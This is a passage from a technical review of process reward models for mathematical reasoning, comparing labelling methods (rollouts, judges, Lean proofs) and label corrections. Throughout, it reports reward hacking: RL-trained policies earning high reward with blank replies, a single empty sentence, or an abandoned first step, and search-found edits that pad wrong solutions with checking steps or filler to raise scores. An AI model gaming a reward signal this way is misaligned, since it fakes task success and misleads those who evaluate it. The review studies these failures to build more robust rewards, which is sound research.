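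(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The other 57% remained after rephrasing. It probably also came mostly from content that the PRM overrated rather than from better reasoning by the policy, because accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero.

In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues found that text optimised against the small Skywork PRM greatly raised that model's scores for flawed solutions, but the attack mostly failed on the two larger PRMs.

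### Whether the labels explain the two failures

Tiwari and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to a difference in what the two PRMs estimate. A small model almost never solves an AIME problem, so an accurate estimate of success after an empty opening would be close to zero, and the policy would have to write something that looked like progress to raise it. An empty opening contains no errors, so a PRM that only detects errors has no basis for giving it a low score.

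The experiment can't establish this, however, because the PRMs differ in much more than their target. One has 1.5 billion parameters and the other 7 billion, and they have different base models and training data. The rules for combining step scores also differ, and taking the minimum can by itself favour empty replies, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. Running the Qwen PRM with the last score would help separate the effect of the label from that of the rule, although a reply consisting of one empty sentence would get the same score under both rules.

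The source of the Skywork PRM's step labels is also uncertain. Skywork's November 2024 model card describes the scores as incremental process rewards but doesn't explain how the team made the labels. Skywork's best-of-64 tests average the step scores, which would be an odd choice if the scores were estimates of success, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used the last score. The run is therefore weak evidence about rollout labels in particular. The label source of the Qwen PRM is better known, since Zhang and colleagues kept only examples on which rollouts and a judge agreed.

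The policy was also very weak relative to its problems. An accuracy of 3–4% is about one of the 30 problems in an AIME year. If every solution in a group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the ones that the PRM overrates most. A perfect reward would have given them all zero, so the policy would have learned nothing from them. The runs show that reward can rise a long way without any gain in accuracy, but they don't show what would have happened on problems that the policy could sometimes solve.

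Skywork's own results suggest that the small PRM helped little on these problems even before anyone trained against it. The card reports best-of-64 selection for three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting for all three, by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points averaged over seven mathematics tests. But on AIME 2024, the PRM and majority voting each solved a total of 13 problems across the three policies. Tiwari and colleagues thus trained a weaker policy on problems where the PRM had not improved on majority voting.

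### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Part of their evidence comes from a test that involved no training, in which they changed either the wording, the reasoning or the question in ordinary solutions from ProcessBench and measured how far the PRM's score moved. For Skywork, this test used the 7-billion-parameter model rather than the smaller one from the training run.

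| Change | Qwen PRM, average change in score | Skywork PRM, average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Text reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
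| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four changes don't alter the mathematics, and the scores barely change. This doesn't contradict the "fluency" reading outright, since the rephrased solutions were as fluent as the originals, but it doesn't support it either. A direct test would reword valid solutions clumsily, or compare clumsy valid solutions with elegant wrong ones.

The fifth row is hard to reconcile with the claim. The researchers changed the numbers in the question but left the solution as it was, so its fluency was the same. The Qwen PRM's score still fell by 0.85 on average, so the score depends heavily on whether the solution's numbers match the question's. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average fall that large is possible only if most of the original solutions had scored very high.

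The PRMs do have serious gaps. The Qwen PRM's score hardly fell when there was no question, and it fell much less for an unrelated question than for altered numbers. The published account of the unrelated question is inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and Qwen mostly fails to, but the averages show a larger fall for Qwen, so it is unclear which PRM handles this case better.

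Some of Skywork's apparent failure to detect errors may come from what it was trained to predict. In the researchers' example of an unfounded assumption, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. A PRM trained on step correctness should give this step a lower score, but the score from a PRM that estimates success should hardly change if the solution still reaches the right answer. Skywork's average drop of 0.15 fits this explanation. Its drop of only 0.45 for altered numbers is harder to explain this way, because changing the numbers will usually make the old answer wrong.

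The training run gives the best evidence that style matters, since rephrasing lowered the PRM's score by 0.169 for the trained policy's solutions, compared with 0.02 for ordinary solutions. One explanation is that training moved the policy towards unusual wording that strongly affects the PRM's score. Another is that the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM is more sensitive to wording in general. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the small PRM would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, "fluency detector" is too strong a description, because these PRMs respond to some errors, although they miss others that the policy learns to exploit during training.

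### Reinforcement learning with different labels

A cleaner test would change only the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) comes close. It compares two PRMs trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels in the usual way.

The other, the unsupervised PRM, used no human labels and no answer key. The researchers inserted a plus or minus sign after each step, with the minus at a proposed first error, and measured the probability that a language model assigned to the signs. They scored about 13 solutions together so that the model could use the earlier ones as examples. They then trained the PRM to propose error positions that gave the signs a high joint probability. Because its training target is a language model's judgement, this PRM is closer to a judge-trained PRM than to one trained on rollouts.

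Both PRMs then supplied rewards in Cheng and colleagues' set-up, which was based on the minimum score. The researchers trained three Qwen policies on the harder MATH problems for up to 532 updates, with three runs for each combination. The table shows results averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Policy | Right answers only | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
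| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |

An asterisk means that at least one run collapsed and that the figure comes from the last version saved before the collapse. This makes the PRM look better, because it assumes that someone notices the collapse and goes back to that version.

Training with the human-labelled PRM failed for all three policies, and it collapsed within 50 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with the unsupervised PRM ran to completion for both mathematics policies, with no sign of exploitation. These policies did slightly better on average than those trained on right answers, which is evidence against the view that a policy trained only on PRM scores will inevitably exploit them. With Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually failed, but in different ways.

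When trained with the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed around update 30, after writing only about 15,000 solutions (512 per update). It began to return blank or nearly blank replies, which scored about 0.65. Because the rule for combining step scores was close to taking the minimum, a full solution could beat that modest score only if its worst step scored above about 0.65. Labellers would have had little reason to judge blank solutions, so the score is probably an extrapolation.

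Under the unsupervised PRM, the policy collapsed around update 100, but its replies still made sense. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly stated that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, then stopped without giving the sum. This reply scored 0.99. The behavior differs slightly from the prediction for correctness labels, since the policy makes one safe claim instead of none.

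The two PRMs differ in training method as well as labels, so the researchers added a control. They used the unsupervised PRM to label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels in the usual way, so it differs from the human-labelled PRM only in its labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B against this third PRM, the policy wrote the entire solution as one long step instead of giving blank replies. In the example they print, that solution is complete and correct.

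The researchers suggest that the kind of exploitation depends mainly on the labels rather than the training method. The control supports this for the change from blank replies to real mathematics. But the same labels led to an abandoned first step with one training method and a complete solution with the other, a difference that matters a great deal to users. Writing everything in one step also makes the PRM something like an ORM, because it then gives only one score.

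These results don't show that human labels are generally easier to exploit. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, Cheng and colleagues' human-labelled PRM lasted until update 270. The newer study used their code and settings, but its human-labelled PRM failed within 50 updates. The kind of label alone therefore can't explain how long a PRM lasts. The control also compares only human labels with a model's labels, so it doesn't test the prediction about rollouts.

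The unsupervised PRM's success is surprising because it is not very good at finding errors. Its mean F1 on ProcessBench is about 48%. Even on the PRM800K solutions it trained on, it placed the first error correctly in only 33% of flawed solutions and accepted 65% of sound ones. Its labels for the control must have been wrong quite often by the human standard, yet they led to milder exploitation. One possible reason is that a PRM strict enough to reject many sound steps might also score vague or empty text lower. The researchers suggest instead that learning without human labels may keep a PRM from overfitting to particular labelling patterns, but they leave the cause open.

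None of this showed up in ordinary selection tests. In best-of-8, the human-labelled PRM reached 60.0% and the unsupervised one 60.1%, while eight other PRMs in the comparison fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. Two PRMs can therefore be equally useful for choosing among eight solutions but behave very differently as training rewards.

### Padding a wrong solution

Training runs are an expensive way to find a PRM's weaknesses, and their results also reflect the weaknesses of the policy. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (August 2026) edits solutions directly instead. It starts from a correct solution and searches for an edit that makes the final answer wrong but raises the PRM's score. The search covers five kinds of edit, such as confident conclusions, formal language and extra "checking" steps, at five strengths each.

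The search mainly targeted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, making 45 attempts per problem on solutions to 107 GSM8K problems. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 successful edits across about 17% of the problems, and the largest score increase was 0.294. When the score was the minimum of the step scores, the search found only one successful edit.

Most of the successful edits added plausible checking steps after the wrong answer. Such steps can raise a solution's average score but not its minimum. Suppose a correct solution has steps scored 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, for an average of 0.80. Changing the last step to a wrong answer might reduce its score to 0.30 and the average to 0.62. Adding six checking steps scored 0.98 each would then raise the average to 0.86, higher than the correct solution's. The minimum would still be 0.30, compared with 0.60 for the correct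 solution.

The checking steps might have worked because they were persuasive, so the study repeated the search with edits that weren't meant to persuade, including meaningless filler and restatements of the goal. All 47 successful edits in this search involved padding. Edits that only corrupted the solution, without adding text, never raised the score. For this PRM, harmless filler works just as well as persuasive wording, so an optimiser doesn't need the latter. This is only weak evidence against the prediction about judges, because a judge supplied just part of the PRM's training labels and the wording came from fixed templates.

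The minimum gave less protection on harder problems. On a sample from MATH, the search found 41 successful edits with the average and 19 with the minimum. The largest gain in score was 0.232 with the average and 0.020 with the minimum. Many successful edits can produce only small gains. Another open PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had more than 600 successful edits under each rule, but none under the average rule raised its score by more than 0.005, a difference that would rarely change which solution best-of-N selects.

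Fine-tuning the Qwen PRM on its own failures reduced the success rate of a fresh search on 54 unused problems from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by about 0.2, compared with 0.333 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned PRM also ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities because it scored both kinds too high. Choosing the training failures at random worked at least as well as taking them from the more elaborate search.

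A search like this can't prove that a PRM is safe. In the study's artificial test with 576 cells of known severity, repairing 96% of the cells still left a worst weakness 62% as severe as the original maximum. The edits also came from a fixed list, which would not limit a policy under training, and none of the five kinds of edit resembles a blank reply.

### PRMs and answer checks in training

Concern about exploitation had already influenced how developers trained reasoning models. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among the methods that had not worked for the company and gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power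 and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking samples and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The later experiments support the third reason as a warning, but it does not always hold, since two policies completed 532 updates of training with the unsupervised PRM. Those policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and their runs were short compared with the training of a commercial model, so they had fewer chances to find a rare fault in the PRM.

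In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues described PRMs as rapidly becoming the backbone of reasoning systems. In May, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reported that the most popular reinforcement learning frameworks still give one reward for the whole response. Both can be true, because the first description includes search as well as training.

A common suggestion is to combine process rewards with outcome checks. Tiwari and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend testing a PRM in a trial training run before relying on it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tried the mixture used by Cheng and colleagues, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems, but it didn't prevent exploitation. The human-labelled PRM still failed with all three policies, and in one run Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with the answer checks than without them. The researchers suggest that checking more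 answers, or giving the checks more weight, might work better.

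## Correcting and combining labels

Researchers know roughly where step labels are wrong, so they can try to correct or discard the wrong ones before training. Each method deals with particular errors, and most leave others in place.

### Keeping labels on which two sources agree

Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons. A completer that is good at mathematics can repair a wrong step, whereas a judge accepts a wrong step when it misses the mistake. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to filter their data. They kept a solution only if the first step from which all eight rollouts failed was also the first error that the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, found, or if neither source found an error.

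Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the ones that passed did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The team trained its released PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on data from a larger pool, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions. Filtering cut the pool from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The PRM's mean F1 on ProcessBench was 73.5%, compared with 61.2% for the much larger judge that had filtered its data. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3%.

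Additional data seems to have helped only when the labels were filtered. With unfiltered rollout labels, mean F1 was 40.1% on the 860,000 solutions and 40.2% in an early trial that appears to have used the larger pool. With filtered labels, it was close to the judge-trained PRM's 46.5% on the 860,000 solutions and reached 73.5% on the larger pool. The two pools contain solutions from different models, so size may not be the only cause of the gain.

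Agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence that the labels are correct when a solution's final answer is right. In the tank problem, nearly every rollout reaches 1/4, so the rollout labels show no error. If the judge marks the cancelled digits as an error, the sources disagree and the filter removes the solution. If the judge misses the error, the sources agree and the solution stays in the data with a label of 1 on step 2. Among solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, the filter therefore tends to keep only those whose error the judge missed.

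The released PRM still located the error in 53.9% of the flawed-process solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Both PRMs presumably learned to locate such errors from mistakes that led to wrong answers.

The two sources can also reject the same valid step. If a step relies on an unfamiliar theorem, the judge may call the step unjustified, and the completer may be unable to continue from it. The judge and the completer both came from the Qwen family, so they may well have shared some gaps in knowledge.

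Filtering also removes many sound solutions to hard problems. Suppose a sound solution has eight steps before its final answer, and the completer has the same chance of success after each of them. If that chance is 90%, the rollouts will almost never produce a false error label. If it is 30%, all eight rollouts from a given step fail about 6% of the time, and about 62% of such solutions receive no false error labels. If it is 10%, only about 1% receive none. A good judge finds no error in the solutions that the rollouts mislabel, so the two sets of labels disagree and the filter discards those solutions. The sound solutions that remain come mostly from problems that the completer can already solve.

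Discarding this data did less harm than keeping it with wrong labels. The released PRM accepted 85.5% of sound OlympiadBench solutions and located 55.7% of the errors in flawed ones. The PRM trained on all the rollout labels accepted 41.3% of the sound solutions and located 12.7% of the errors.

### Discounting mistakes that the completer repairs

Xie and colleagues correct the rollout count for each step instead of discarding the whole solution. A language model checks whether each successful rollout reached the right answer by explicitly revising or rejecting the step being labelled. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The program then computes the hard label as usual.

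If seven of eight rollouts from the faulty list of primes that includes 9 succeed, and all seven do so by removing the 9, the corrected count is zero and the label changes from 1 to 0. But the label stays at 1 if the checking model misses even one repair. If the model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each repair, it would catch all seven only about 21% of the time.

The correction misses some false positives because a completer can reach the right answer without revising the wrong step. It might ignore a wrong running total and use a formula instead, or copy 1/4 from the tank solution. The correction also doesn't help with sound steps that the completer failed to finish, because it can only change a label from 1 to 0.

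With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the checking model, correction raised the labels' F1 against the human labels in PRM800K by 3.3 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on the completer, and their accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points. Accuracy after correction was 66.7% to 69.3%, so about a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones.

Xie and colleagues deal with the remaining noise by letting the PRM revise its own training labels. They train it once, score every step, and compare each score r with the current label y. The new label is

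y′ = r if |r − y| > δ, and y′ = y otherwise

They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process, for three rounds in all, with δ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

If a PRM can't tell a group of steps apart and 80% of them have the label 1, it learns to score them all at 0.8. In the first round of relabelling, the labels of 1 are close enough to that score to stay, while the labels of 0 become 0.8, which raises the average label to 0.96. This repairs false negatives if the steps are sound, but if they are wrong steps that usually received a false positive, it overwrites the few correct labels. Relabelling therefore strengthens the majority label among similar steps, and it depends on the earlier correction to make that majority right.

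The researchers tested all this on 128,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model for the PRM. The table gives the share of errors located, the share of sound solutions accepted, and the mean F1 over all four parts of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | MATH: errors / sound | OlympiadBench: errors / sound | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 21.5% / 77.8% | 12.6% / 60.1% | 30.4% |
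| Repairs discounted | 41.9% / 78.5% | 22.5% / 61.2% | 44.3% |
| Repairs discounted, then relabelled | 55.2% / 79.8% | 35.8% / 60.5% | 57.4% |

The accuracies printed for the middle model imply a mean F1 of about 47%, so it is slightly uncertain how much each stage contributed to the gain. The overall gain is large and comes almost entirely from finding more errors. Xie and colleagues present relabelling as a remedy for false negatives in particular, but the PRM still rejected about 40% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. Either the false negatives on hard problems were too consistent for relabelling to correct, or the rejections had another cause.

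The score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 with repairs discounted, and to 35.8 after relabelling, which is the intended effect on false positives.

The benefit for selecting solutions was smaller. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the policy, best-of-8 accuracy on four tests rose from 71.5% with the original PRM to 74.7% and then to 75.9% with the fully corrected one. The policy's most likely solution was right 72.7% of the time, so selecting with the original PRM did worse than simply using that solution. The fully corrected PRM only matched majority voting, which reached 75.8%.

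### Adjusting for the completer's strength

A soft label of 0.4 is a bad sign if the completer nearly always solves the problem, but a good sign if it seldom does. SCAN (Ding et al.) corrects for this by dividing the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. It uses this adjusted label only near the apparent error, which is the first step, e, from which every rollout fails. Steps from e − 2 onwards get the adjusted label, and earlier steps get a label of 1.

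Suppose a completer solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch, and a wrong solution to that problem has six steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in eight rollouts | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SCAN label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0 |

Step 5 gets a label of 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31. If the real mistake is in step 5 and the completer sometimes repairs it, this label is much better than the hard label of 1. However, step 4 gets only 0.63 even if it is sound. A weaker completer that solves the problem 40% of the time and succeeds in two of eight rollouts from step 4 would give that step the same label, since 0.25 / 0.4 is also 0.63. Dividing by each completer's solve rate therefore makes it easier to combine labels from several completers.

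The window is two steps long because rollouts usually place an error slightly too late. A window of zero gives ordinary hard labels, and a window as long as the solution gives soft labels throughout. Ding and colleagues found that two steps worked well.

SCAN also limits its data to problems that the completer solves often enough. It labels every step 1 in solutions with right answers, without running rollouts on them. This saves computation but mislabels any flawed steps in those solutions. On ProcessBench, SCAN cut the share of solutions with a misplaced first error from 56.2% to 19.1% for a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen one. Part of this reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the completers rarely solve.

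The headline result is a rise in mean F1 from 19.9% to 59.1% after Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained as a PRM on 197,000 SCAN examples. The 19.9% is the model's score when prompted as a judge, without any PRM training, so the rise includes the effect of PRM training itself and overstates the effect of the corrections. The final score is 2.6 points above that of the PRM trained on PRM800K.

Another experiment isolates SCAN's contribution better. Ding and colleagues built two sets of 100,000 examples, one with ordinary rollout labels and one with SCAN labels, and filtered both for agreement with a judge, QwQ-32B. With SCAN, mean F1 rose from 52.5% to 60.8% and best-of-8 accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%, so correcting rollout labels helps even when a judge filters them afterwards.

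The remaining errors are mostly logical and conceptual. In a small sample of flawed solutions, the SCAN-trained PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

### Two scores instead of one

All these methods try to turn rollout labels into better labels for step correctness. But guided search also needs an estimate of how likely a sound partial solution is to reach a correct answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiRM, a model that gives each step two scores. The first is trained on judge labels from DeepSeek-V3 and estimates whether the step is correct. The second is trained on rollout labels and estimates the chance of success. The two share one language model, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses.

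For search, BiRM combines them as

f = g + βh

where g summarises the correctness scores so far, for example by their product, h is the estimated chance of success, and β sets its weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the cost still to come.

The table shows how this worked on a 500-problem test from MATH, with the policy and all the reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

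| Selection method | Best-of-128 | Best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 57.6% |
| ORM | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| PRM for correctness | 60.3% | 58.4% |
| PRM with *Math-Shepherd* labels | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| BiRM | 62.4% | 63.4% |

The ordinary PRM got worse as the pool grew, while BiRM improved. In beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, BiRM reached 46.1% on the same test with Llama-3.1-8B and 100 samples, compared with 42.3% for the PRM and 41.1% for the ORM.

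The gain may not come from separating the two meanings. Averaging two imperfect models can reduce errors even if both estimate the same quantity, and the main experiments didn't include a pair of correctness scores for comparison. Chen and colleagues also improved results by adding the scores of an existing ORM and PRM, without training them together.

Adding the scores also brings back part of the original problem, because a wrong step can outrank a sound one. With β = 1, the cancelled digits in the tank solution might get 0.1 for correctness and 0.95 for success, a total of 1.05. A sound opening to a difficult proof might get 0.95 and 0.05, a total of only 1.00. Chen and colleagues found that BiRM detected wrong steps in PRMBench more accurately than a PRM for correctness or a model of success alone. But they scored best-of-N and beam search only by final answers, so a wrong step that led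 to a right answer would not lower those results. A user who cares about sound reasoning could set a minimum correctness score and compare success scores only among the steps that pass.

### Labels from a proof checker

A different approach replaces the judge's opinion with a mechanical check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies whether each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary English.

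Translating an existing English proof into Lean takes expert effort, so one model wrote both versions together. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier part of the data, received a theorem and wrote numbered steps, each pairing an English sentence with matching Lean code. The model never saw Lean's output, because it might then have corrected its mistakes before they were labeled. Steps before the first failure in Lean get a 1, and the failing step and all later steps get a 0.

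A step with correct mathematics can also fail because its code is wrong. A second model call therefore reads Lean's error message, tries once to fix the syntax, and classifies the failure. It also checks whether the English matches the code. The procedure produced 10,634 usable proofs with 152,005 step labels from about 17,800 theorems.

The labels of 1 are much more reliable than the labels of 0. When Lean accepts a step, its formal version is proved, but a rejection shows only that that attempt failed. In an audit of the data before final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these 20 were coding failures, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was classified as one.

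That only partly solved the problem. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. If this rate held for the final dataset, about 1,800 of its 4,264 flawed proofs would have their first 0 label on a sound step. The auditor could be wrong too, and it comes from the same developer as the models that wrote the proofs.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before labelling the steps, on either these labels or the human labels in PRM800K, using the same number of updates for each. The benchmarks in the table use different measures, so only scores within a column are comparable.

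| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench favours the Lean-trained model because the benchmark's labels come from the same procedure as the training data. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contain solutions to Olympiad-level problems, are better evidence that Lean labels help. But on ProcessBench, training on Lean labels barely improved the model and left it 8.1 points behind the version trained on PRM800K.

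A difference in standards may explain some of this. Lean rejects a true claim that the code doesn't justify, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution. A longer training run that finished on Lean labels supports this explanation, since it scored higher on the other four benchmarks but only 72.6 on ProcessBench. The approach also needs theorems that already exist in Lean. About 98% of them came from two public collections, which mainly cover algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems.

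*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes work by Kamoi and colleagues (2026) that also trains step-level verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation. Bhat objects that any such verifier is still a learned model that can be gamed, however good its labels are, and prefers to check each step with a program while the system is running. This is possible when every intermediate result has a specification to check against, as with a call to a software tool. Ordinary English proofs have no such specification, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a model to read them.

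### Whether better labels make a PRM harder to exploit

A PRM that detects errors well is not necessarily robust when a policy is trained against it, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the clearest example. It was trained on filtered labels, yet the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against it earned full reward for a single empty sentence. The unsupervised PRM has a much lower F1 but withstood complete training runs with two policies.

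Consensus filtering may have contributed to this weakness. The opening "Let's solve this problem step by step" contains no error, so the judge gives it a 1 whether or not the completer can solve the problem. If the completer can solve it, some rollouts succeed and the opening gets a 1 from both sources. If the problem is too hard for the completer, all the rollouts fail and the opening gets a 0 from the completer. The filter then discards the example because the two labels differ. This removes most of the labels that could have trained the PRM to give an empty opening a low score on a hard problem.

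The other corrections to rollout labels wouldn't supply such labels either. The method of Xie and colleagues doesn't change the label of an empty sentence, because no rollout has to revise the sentence. SCAN divides the completer's success rate after a sentence by its success rate on the whole problem. An empty sentence barely changes the completer's chance of success, so its label is close to 1.

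BiRM is more likely to resist this exploit, since its success score should be low for an empty opening to a hard problem. A policy could still learn to write text that raises both scores, and Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy against them. Their best-of-512 results show only that BiRM is better than an ordinary PRM at selecting among solutions from a fixed policy.

The filtered PRM also has mixed results in selection. On three test sets that Zhang and colleagues used with both 8 and 64 samples, it beat majority voting by an average of 2.2 points with 8 samples and 0.5 points with 64. The two runs may have differed in other ways, since majority voting did worse on one of the sets with 64 samples than with 8. Both Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues report selection only among eight solutions, which is a weak test of a PRM.

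None of these groups used its corrected PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues list how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question, Xie and colleagues cite a lack of computing power, and Ding and colleagues warn that PRMs remain vulnerable to reward hacking, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A direct test of the corrected labels would be to train two PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions, one with the original labels and one with the corrected ones, and then train the same policy against each. The test would have to measure when the policy's accuracy stops rising with the reward, because a higher F1 on ordinary solutions is little evidence of how a PRM will score blank replies, padding or abandoned first steps.
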